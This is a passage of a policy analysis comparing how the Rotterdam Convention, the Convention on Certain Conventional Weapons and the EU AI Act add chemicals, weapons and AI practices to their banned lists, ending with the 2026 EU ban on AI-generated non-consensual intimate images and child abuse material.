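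Consensus can still produce listings after long delays. The parties listed carbosulfan eight years after the committee recommended it. They also listed a concentrated form of fenthion, an insecticide that African farmers spray against flocks of grain-eating birds, ten years after agreeing that it met the criteria. Countries that used the two products had delayed the listings. The secretariat had recently run a webinar on other ways to control the birds, and one observer wondered whether such support had persuaded the objectors. Producer countries were blocking almost all of the eight chemicals that failed to be listed in 2025, and advice on substitutes does little to change their interests.

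### Chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers mix into cement. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria for listing, but they have never agreed to list it. The 2017 refusal was the sixth in a row, according to NTUC Phl's trade union report *Asbestos blocked for 6th time from hazardous substances list*. The parties refused again in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, bringing the total to ten.

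A UN spokesman named some of the 2011 objectors (Insurance Journal, 2011). The names for 2013 and 2015 come from The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* and Larson's *Russia helps block export restriction on asbestos* (2015). *UN Convention Defiled*, a campaigner's account by Kazan-Allen, names the 2023 objectors, and *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2025 speakers.

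| Objector | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kyrgyzstan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zimbabwe | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Vietnam | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
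| Belarus | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Syria | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Pakistan | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Laos | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Belarus was a new party in 2025, so its 2017 objection could not have blocked the listing of asbestos. Canada and Ukraine later changed sides and spoke in favor of the listing in 2023, after Canada had closed its asbestos mines.

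In 2025 Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. India, Belarus, Laos and Kyrgyzstan pointed to chrysotile's importance to their economies. An employers' group from Kazakhstan defended jobs in the chrysotile cement industry, and a pro-chrysotile union alliance said workers knew how to use the material safely.

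The scientific objection is weak. The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies all forms of asbestos as causes of cancer in humans. Even real doubt about safe use would not be reason enough to oppose a listing, which only requires exporters to respect importers' decisions. Kazakhstan could keep selling to any country willing to buy.

The economic objection is that producers might lose customers if chrysotile is listed. Unions and the Swiss aid group Solidar Suisse said that the industry cites the absence of a listing as a sign that chrysotile is safe. If so, blocking the listing becomes more commercially valuable with each conference.

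### Attempts to change the consensus rule

In 2023, after talks that began in 2015, Switzerland and 13 other sponsors proposed a new annex to the Rotterdam Convention for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference had failed to list. Parties that ratified the change could have added chemicals to the annex by a three-quarters vote when consensus failed, and the consent procedure would have applied among those parties. Opponents of the veto had enough votes to debate the proposal but not to adopt it.

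China argued that the proposal amounted to a change to Annex III, which requires consensus under the treaty. Others objected that two lists would confuse importers, or that the sponsors had altered their text too late. The United States, which attended as an observer, warned that the proposal would set a troubling precedent. Supporters replied that they had tried everything else. Arthur Frank of Drexel University had told Chemistry World in 2017 that the chrysotile veto was "the tyranny of the minority" (*Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*).

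Russia twice challenged the president's decision to hold a vote and lost both times by secret ballot. The amendment then received 92 of 132 votes (70 per cent), seven short of the 99 it needed. Kazan-Allen complains that delaying tactics had pushed the vote so late that many delegates had left. Nine more parties had taken part in the earlier ballots, but even if all nine had returned and voted in favour, the amendment would have received 101 of 141 votes, five short. India said that the 40 opponents represented more than half the world's population, but nobody could check this because the ballot was secret.

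Many governments want to keep a veto over listing other chemicals. Argentina, Brazil and Saudi Arabia defended consensus decision-making in 2023, yet all three spoke in favour of listing chrysotile in 2025. At that meeting, Argentina opposed listing the weedkillers paraquat and acetochlor, the fungicide iprodione, and mercury.

In 2025, Kazakhstan tried to change the rules in the other direction. It proposed dropping any item that the conference had failed to complete after three ordinary meetings, saying that this would save time and that parties could resubmit a chemical with updated data. Allan and colleagues reported that Colombia, the EU, Guinea, Tonga and others suggested voting after three failed attempts instead. Kazakhstan withdrew its proposal after the debate. Brazil's plan for a permanent committee on the treaty's effectiveness also failed, and the conference agreed instead to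 train committee members, translate their handbook and collect information.

The consensus rule therefore survived. The parties also postponed a separate dispute over the voting clause in their rules of procedure, which has for years been in square brackets, marking it as not agreed. Both that clause and the eight chemicals that were not listed go to the next conference, due in Panama City in April 2027.

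### Voting rules and the cost of a listing

Chlorpyrifos is the closest comparison between the two treaties. On 4 May 2025, the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it. Four days later, during the same two weeks of meetings, the Rotterdam parties could not agree on the weaker measure of requiring consent to its import, because Russia objected in the final session that the pesticide did not meet the Rotterdam criteria.

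The result fits the view that consensus rules cause deadlock, but the treaties also differ in the burden a listing places on governments. On paper, the Stockholm listing is far more burdensome because it ends production and use, but governments can obtain an exemption or opt out, and developing countries can apply for money. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, set aside $413 million for the Stockholm Convention in its latest funding round. The Rotterdam Convention has no fund of its own, and its listings apply to all parties.

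Rotterdam listings can also have effects the treaty does not prescribe. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's code on pesticides treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and a separate global agreement sets a target of ending the use of highly hazardous pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina says private certifiers treat a listing as a ban and shut its farmers out of markets. Observers answered that certifiers had often restricted these chemicals before any listing. The trade objection is weakest for chlorpyrifos, because its Stockholm listing would already classify it as highly hazardous.

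The Stockholm parties also rarely vote. The possibility of a vote may make objectors more willing to bargain, but the exemptions and opt-outs could have the same effect without it. Because the two treaties differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show how much each feature contributes. The chemicals differ too. Chrysotile is a mineral and could never qualify as an organic pollutant, so no Stockholm vote can show how its producers would behave there.

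The case for allowing a vote is strongest for chrysotile. In 2025, 34 speakers supported listing it, including the EU on behalf of its 27 members, and seven opposed it. A three-quarters rule would probably have been enough to list it. But Russia and Kazakhstan would then have had to decide whether to carry out a listing they had voted against, and the Rotterdam Convention relies on exporting countries to police their own companies. An opt-out like Stockholm's would not solve this, because the exporters would be the first to use it. The annex proposed in 2023 had the same weakness, since it would have bound only the states that ratified it.

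## New weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons its drafters considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties add a weapon by adopting a separate protocol on it. They banned blinding lasers this way in 1995 but failed to agree on a protocol on cluster munitions in 2011. Since 2014 they have been discussing autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

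### How a weapon gets its own protocol

The CCW is a framework treaty whose bans are all in its protocols. The original three protocols covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and may then choose among the rest. A new protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to it.

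Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol on a kind of weapon that existing protocols do not cover. If a majority of the parties agree, the depositary must call a conference open to all states. That conference adopts a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus, meaning that no delegation objected. They have kept to consensus since, so one state can block a protocol, much as Russia or Kazakhstan can block a listing under the Rotterdam Convention.

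Governments that dislike a proposed CCW protocol often prefer to block it rather than let others adopt it and then never ratify, because a protocol sets a public standard. Campaigners and allies can press a state to follow it even if the state has not ratified, and lawyers may later argue that it reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

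### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A strong enough laser pulse destroys part of the retina before the victim can blink, and doctors cannot repair the damage. At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger of lasers built to blind soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts between 1989 and 1991.

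The weapons were close to deployment. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes kilometres away. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to disable optical sights, which could also blind the person looking through them. Human Rights Watch published reports on the American programmes in 1995. In September of that year the US Defense Department, which had resisted a ban, renounced lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and in October it cancelled the rifle-mounted laser. The parties adopted Protocol IV on 13 October at a conference in Vienna. They had called the conference mainly to address landmines, but could not agree on them.

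Protocol IV prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves the victim with vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from something that a healthy eye can make out at 200 feet.

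Much lies outside this definition:

- A soldier looking through binoculars or a magnifying gunsight does not have "unenhanced vision", so a laser designed to injure only such soldiers escapes the ban.
- Blinding that happens as a side effect of lawful laser use, including attacks on optical equipment, is not a violation, though parties must take precautions against it.
- Dazzlers, which blind for a short time, remain legal. US troops later used them at checkpoints in Iraq.
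- States may develop, make and store the banned weapons, and the protocol provides for no inspections.

Sweden and the ICRC had wanted a wider rule against deliberate blinding as a method of warfare. The narrower text suited the major powers because it let them keep their range-finders, target markers and anti-sensor lasers, and the weapon they gave up had no advantage over bullets against enemy soldiers. They also had reason to fear that others would use cheap portable lasers to blind their own soldiers. Public revulsion made such weapons harder to keep, and few companies had money at stake.

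The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force on 30 July 1998, less than three years after its adoption. China joined that year and Russia in 1999, but the United States did not join until 2009. The ICRC called it the first ban since that on exploding bullets in 1868 to come before a weapon's use in battle. No army is known to have fielded blinding lasers on a large scale since. It is hard to tell how much of that is due to the protocol, because the weapons' lack of military value made the ban easy to accept and would have held many armies back anyway.

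### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets and shells that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many fail to explode and later kill farmers and children. In 2003 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but it did not restrict the weapons themselves. After Israel used cluster munitions heavily in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, states including Austria, Mexico and Sweden asked that year's review conference for a mandate to negotiate limits, but the conference did not agree.

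Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 of them committed in February 2007 to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states meeting in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of nearly all such weapons. It entered into force on 1 August 2010. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not take part in the negotiations and have never joined.

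Most of those states preferred to deal with the matter in the CCW, where nobody could outvote them, and the talks there began in earnest only after the Oslo process had started. The draft protocol that reached the November 2011 review conference would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. It would have let states keep newer ones that had a safeguard, such as a mechanism to destroy bomblets that failed to explode, and continue using newer ones without a safeguard for up to twelve years.

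The United States argued that the states outside the Oslo treaty held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stocks, so even modest limits on those states would remove more weapons than a total ban among states that had few. Several parties to the Oslo treaty were ready to accept a protocol. On the last day, about fifty states rejected the text, which the ICRC and campaigners also opposed. The opponents objected that governments had never followed a ban with a weaker treaty on the same weapon, and that the new text would give legal cover to munitions that most of the world had just condemned. The conference closed without a protocol.

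The argument over whether to negotiate weapons bans outside the CCW has continued. The case for doing so is that the Oslo process went from declaration to a signed treaty on cluster munitions in less than two years, after states in the CCW had refused even to begin negotiations. By the end of 2023 the treaty's parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing some 179 million bomblets. The case against is that Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, the United States has supplied them to Ukraine, and Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

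Leaving also changed what was possible inside the CCW. Before 2008, a weak protocol would have been an improvement on no rule at all. Afterwards, many states saw it as a step back. They were able to block it in 2011 because the consensus rule, which had driven the willing states out in 2006, allowed any one state to prevent adoption.

### Autonomous weapons: from expert meetings to a draft

Parties to the CCW held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a page on the digital policy site Digital Watch. At the end of 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which has met in most years since. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

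In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument (United Nations, 2025). The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on that text. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the Convention.

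The version of 18 December 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows the general approach. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) It combines bans with conditions of use. Three uses are prohibited:

- using a system that cannot comply with the laws of war, for instance because it is inherently indiscriminate;
- using a system whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as those laws require in the circumstances;
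- attacking civilians or civilian objects with one.

States would also refrain from making, storing or transferring systems that cannot comply with the laws of war, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. Protocol IV on lasers has no rule against production.

For all other systems, the draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that a system can be shut down in time. The machine should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, including by learning during the operation. Before deployment, states should test systems in realistic simulations and review their legality, and repeat the review after major changes. Most of these safeguards are worded as things states "should" do, unlike the draft's firm bans.

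The group adopted its final elements by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings in three years. By then the text was shorter. At a preparatory meeting the following week (automatic UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. France said the missing items included legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and details of testing. Some of these points had been in the December draft. The United States also named the review of modified systems among the questions that needed more time.

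### Why autonomy is harder to describe than a laser

A technician can measure a laser's power and wavelength and work out what it would do to an eye. Autonomy, however, is a division of work between people and a machine, and it can change while the hardware stays the same. A drone flown by remote control might choose its own targets after a software update, and an inspector who examined only the hardware would see no difference. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an explainer from the Turkish broadcaster Anews, adds that many military drones are not autonomous and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

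The December draft therefore defines an autonomous weapon by its functions, as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. If a weapon must perform all three tasks, a government could take its system out of the definition by leaving one of them nominally to a person. At the September 2025 session, delegates disputed whether "identify" belonged in the definition and discussed alternative wording from the ICRC, according to Varella's (2025) report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

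The group then had to decide whether to judge a system by its purpose or its capability. The drafters of the laser protocol chose purpose, so a maker can argue that its laser was designed for something else. The group rejected that test for autonomous weapons. On its last day the chair explained, according to the automatic United Nations transcript, that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its main function or its designers' intent.

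He also distinguished targets that people have chosen from targets that the machine finds. If a crew spots a column of ten tanks and fires missiles that divide the ten among themselves, the crew has chosen the group of targets, so missiles that can do only this fall outside the definition. The definition covers missiles that can search a valley for any tank and attack what they find, because people have specified only a class of objects. A missile that can do both seems to meet the capability test even when the crew has picked out the column.

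A definition this broad covers weapons that few governments want to ban. For decades, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The prohibition therefore needs a further test, and the draft bases it on a system's effects in the circumstances of its use. The same weapon could be lawful over open sea and unlawful in a town, so soldiers and lawyers must judge each case. Protocol IV, by contrast, prohibits armies from using blinding lasers anywhere.

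The December text allows for later modification of the definition and for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". States could use this provision to keep the definition up to date as the technology develops, or to negotiate exemptions for weapons they favour.

### What the main states and the campaigners want

The disagreement is mostly about whether existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that the laws of war already apply in full, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Supporters of a treaty answer that governments will interpret general rules differently, and that nobody can be sure of controlling a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. The table lists some governments' positions at that meeting.

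| State | On new rules | Next step it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is sufficient; each state should decide how to exercise control | A new mandate for discussion |
| United States | Clarify how existing law applies | Several years of work, with more sessions and specialist subgroups |
| China | Develop rules within the CCW | A mandate that all parties accept |
| India | Avoid stigmatising the technology or hindering research | Enough time for further deliberation |
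| France | Combine prohibitions with regulation | Possibly negotiations, but a mandate that can win consensus |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, perhaps with political commitments beside it | Negotiations |
| Austria | A protocol | Negotiations, concluded as soon as possible |

It is unclear from China's careful wording whether it would accept binding limits. The United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding summit declaration on military AI in February 2026. Türkiye agreed to the September text only on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and it opposed using the group's work as the basis of a binding treaty. It also put on record that its acceptance did not mean the text reflected customary law, a concern that leads states to resist even documents they would never have to ratify.

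ICRC (2026) asked for more than the group had agreed to. It proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Those other weapons could then not attack a bridge or a house that became a military target only because soldiers were using it. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban systems that target people, as well as any that humans cannot meaningfully control.

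### The Review Conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The group's chair had already said in March that states would miss this date, the Indian news site ThePrint reported. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority vote, backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the Review Conference open these negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

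The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference president said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

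The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" and saying that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, which asked the group only to formulate elements of an instrument. The group still needs the agreement of states that have said they do not want the instrument to be binding.

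The conditions that helped the 1995 ban on blinding lasers are mostly missing for autonomous weapons. Only a few states had blinding lasers, and they could give them up with little loss. Autonomous functions are spreading through the arsenals of the powers that would have to accept limits, and Russia openly describes them as an advantage. Reuters reported growing alarm over the use of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though Anews notes that public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a given attack. It is probably too late to ban the whole class before deployment. States could still ban systems that nobody has yet fielded widely, or particular uses of existing ones.

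Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to start a process outside the CCW. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa spoke against this in September, though South Africa, unlike Russia, wants negotiations. A treaty concluded elsewhere could ban more and come sooner, as the cluster munitions treaty did. The states furthest ahead with the technology would probably not join, and they could then propose a weaker CCW protocol, which the treaty's members would have reason to block.

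In September, Panama suggested another option, using Article 8. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 as ready to negotiate. If all 66 signed a request, the depositary would have to call a conference on a new protocol, whether or not Russia or the United States agreed. Opponents could not prevent the negotiations from starting, though they could still refuse consensus at the end.

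## The first additions to the EU's list of banned AI practices

The EU's AI Act is a 2024 law that regulates artificial intelligence in all 27 member states. Article 5 lists the AI practices it bans. In July 2026 the EU extended this list for the first time, adding AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

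The Act is a regulation, a kind of EU law that binds companies and public bodies directly. Member states do not ratify it, and unlike parties to the Stockholm Convention, they cannot opt out of a new entry.

### The original list and its penalties

Article 5 began with eight bans:

- manipulating people in ways that override their free will and cause serious harm;
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty;
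- social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them unfairly because of the score;
- predicting from someone's profile alone that they will commit a crime;
- collecting facial images in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- reading people's emotions at work or in education;
- sorting people by their bodily features to infer traits such as political views or sexual orientation;
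- identifying people in public places in real time for the police.

Most of these entries ban a technology only in a particular setting or for a particular purpose. An employer may not use software that reads emotions from faces, except for narrow medical or safety reasons, but a shop may use it on customers. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, police may identify people in real time in a few cases, under strict safeguards. As an example of banned manipulation, EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) describes a toy whose voice assistant encourages children to do something dangerous.

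The eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). A company that breaks one can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €700 million.

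### Two lists and two ways to change them

A second list in the Act, Annex III, covers high-risk uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who may receive public benefits. Companies may sell systems for these uses if they meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight.

Under Article 7, the European Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself through a delegated act, a rule made under a power that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments vote, have given it. A new use must fall within an area that Annex III already covers and be at least as risky as the uses listed there. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by three more. Some treaties have a similar objection procedure, but here an objection from either institution stops the change for everybody.

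The Commission cannot change the bans by delegated act, because Article 5, which contains them, is not among the provisions that Article 97 of the Act lets it change that way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 97 and gave the Commission two further powers, but neither concerns the bans. EU treaty law lets legislators delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and a ban that can end a whole line of business would be hard to describe as non-essential.

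Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses needs changing, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. Adding a ban still takes a new law, which the Commission has to propose and Parliament and the Council both have to approve. The Council can approve it by a qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. One government therefore cannot block a new ban, although it could block a listing under the Rotterdam Convention.

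### Grok and the gap in the 2024 Act

Software that undresses people in photographs existed long before the Act. These programs estimate the shape of a person's body under their clothes and generate a matching nude (Euronews, 2026). Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of the underlying technology to 2017. In 2024, legislators dealt with deepfakes, AI-made images or recordings that pass for real, mainly by requiring labels. Under that rule, a company that made a fake nude of a real woman could comply by labelling it as artificial. The harm was foreseeable, but it became much easier to cause.

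In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Within days, users were making realistic sexual images of women and girls without their consent, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Some images appeared to show minors.

Sources differ on the scale. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics estimated at least 6,700 sexual images over 5 and 6 January, according to Briefly, while Euronews gives about 6,700 an hour. At the hourly rate, users would have made about 160,000 images a day and a million in just over six days, which fits Entrevue's figure of millions of images better than the lower estimate does.

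A Commission spokesperson called the images "appalling" and "clearly illegal", and the Commission opened a formal investigation under the EU's rules for online platforms. X limited what the tool would produce. Existing law therefore had some effect on a large platform, but it did not ban companies from offering such tools.

### From Spain's proposal to the Official Journal

When the scandal broke, Parliament and the Council were already working on a bill to amend the AI Act. The Commission had proposed this bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025 to simplify the Act and postpone its requirements for high-risk AI systems. The proposal contained no new bans.

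In the Council, Spain proposed adding a ban to the list. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects member states' reactions from late February. Ireland supported using the bill to add a ban but asked for careful drafting. Slovenia supported Spain's aim and warned against duplicating existing EU laws. Belgium also agreed with the aim, but said the addition should not delay the bill and wanted to see the Council lawyers' opinion. Finland opposed anything that would complicate the negotiations and gave new bans as an example.

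Delay was a concern because the high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. If the bill passed after that date, companies would have had to comply with rules that legislators were about to postpone.

The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak initiated the ban in Parliament, according to Politico reporting relayed in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Sergey Lagodinsky, another Green member, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem, so he had decided to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it" instead of reprimanding platforms. Lawmakers agreed on a package of amendments on 11 March 2026. Parliament's position that month, described in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, combined the ban with fixed dates for the postponed duties.

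Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, which the Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Parliament approved the text in June. The Council followed on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline that had worried Finland. Companies then had a little over four months to adapt before the bans applied.

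The EU went from scandal to binding ban in about eleven months. It moved that quickly in large part because legislators could use a bill already under negotiation and did not have to wait for the Commission to prepare and propose a new one.

### What the new entries ban

The text in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, adds two bans to the list of banned AI practices, points (ba) and (bb), and two paragraphs, 1a and 1b, that limit their reach. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a law firm summary, also counts two new prohibitions, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* counts three new provisions. The count of three may reflect the three situations the bans cover, which the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) sets out.

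Point (ba) makes it illegal to supply or use AI that creates or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or showing the person in sexually explicit activity. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the making of the material.

Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It exempts activities that national law permits, such as police investigations. The exemption can also protect testers who try to make a system produce such material to check its safeguards.

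These two points would reach almost any capable image generator if they stood alone. Paragraph 1a prevents this by setting separate tests for suppliers and users. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- the system's intended purpose is to make the banned material;
- the banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

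A deployer, an organisation or professional that uses an AI system, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making the banned material. People who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons are not deployers under the Act, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate does not break Article 5, though this may be a crime under national law.

The table applies these tests to invented cases involving adults.

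| Case | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold to undress people in photographs without asking them | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban by making such images |
| An image generator with no filters, which makes nudes of real people on request | Breaks the ban | Breaks it only by making such images |
| The same generator with up-to-date filters, which a determined user gets round | Complies, if it corrects the misuse it learns of | Breaks the ban |
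| An openly released model that someone else retrains to remove its filters | Original developer probably complies | Breaks the ban by making such images |
| A shopping app that shows customers in clothes they might buy | Complies | Complies |

The second and third cases matter most for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. (The term is unrelated to the general-purpose criterion for chemical weapons.) A company can keep such a model on the market by building in adequate safeguards. The recitals, the regulation's opening explanatory paragraphs, suggest removing harmful material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of abuse. The ban concerns what companies put on the market, and the recitals make clear that companies remain free to develop the technical ability to make images.

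According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The standard should therefore rise as filtering improves, without a new amendment, but this also makes the limit less certain. Under the recitals, providers are expected to account for foreseeable ways of getting round the filters that require no significant technical changes, so a company whose filters fail against a well-known trick could be in breach.

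The definition of intimate material does not cover all the kinds of images involved in the scandal that led to it. According to UA.News, Grok produced fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts do not show, so the new ban probably would not cover such images. Paragraph 1b also excludes edits, such as changing the background, that do not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown.

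### The dispute over the procedure

In June 2026 the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, urged Parliament to reject the whole bill. In their joint paper, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the groups accepted that the harms were real and severe but objected that legislators had rushed the bans and bypassed Article 112, under which the Commission could propose new bans each year after proper study and public consultation. The bill was supposed to contain only technical simplification, and the Commission had produced no robust impact assessment for it. The groups warned that any majority could use the same shortcut to weaken protections.

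Their criticism of the preparation is well founded. Recital 10 mentions the duty of review in Article 112 but does not cite a completed review. Another recital justifies the bans partly because they clarify companies' obligations. That reason would fit a bill about implementation problems, but a new ban does more than clarify an obligation.

Parliament and the Council would still have taken the final decision, under the same voting rules, on any proposal that followed a yearly review under Article 112. However, only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. Members of Parliament could ask it for a ban, though they could not compel it to act. But they could amend a bill it had already sent them. Lagodinsky thought the Commission had done too little, and waiting for the yearly review would have meant relying on the institution he was criticising.

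Supporters mainly cited the urgency of a ban and the nature of the harm. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, said that the targeted systems strip the clothes from photographs of real people, overwhelmingly women and children, to degrade them for profit. The gaming site Attack of the Fanboy reported his remarks in *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*. When the ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing images after the harm, or being transparent about them, was not nearly enough. The recitals also refer to an "urgent need" for an explicit ban. None of this shows that taking a few months to consult would have done too much harm, but the supporters had no guarantee that the Commission would ever propose a ban.

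Critics also objected to the wording, for opposite reasons. EDRi feared that it was too broad and could affect consensual adult material, sex workers, sexual health information and security research. It also warned against holding companies liable just because someone had tricked a general-purpose system. Paragraph 1a and the recitals partly address these concerns by protecting companies with adequate safeguards and excluding consensual material. Companies still have an incentive to block too much, because they risk a fine of up to 7 per cent of turnover if their filters are too weak, while Article 5 sets no penalty for blocking lawful images.

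Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, thought the ban was too narrow because it protects only identifiable victims. The researcher Silvia Semenzin argued that the person who makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, rather than the victim having to prove there was none. The recitals partly address her point, because under them a system intended for making intimate images should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

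EDRi also complained about what legislators had left off the list. Border and police authorities may still use emotion recognition, and EU-based companies can still develop systems that Article 5 bans and sell them abroad. The groups saw these omissions as a sign that harms get onto the list when they attract political and media attention.

### The duties that the same law postponed

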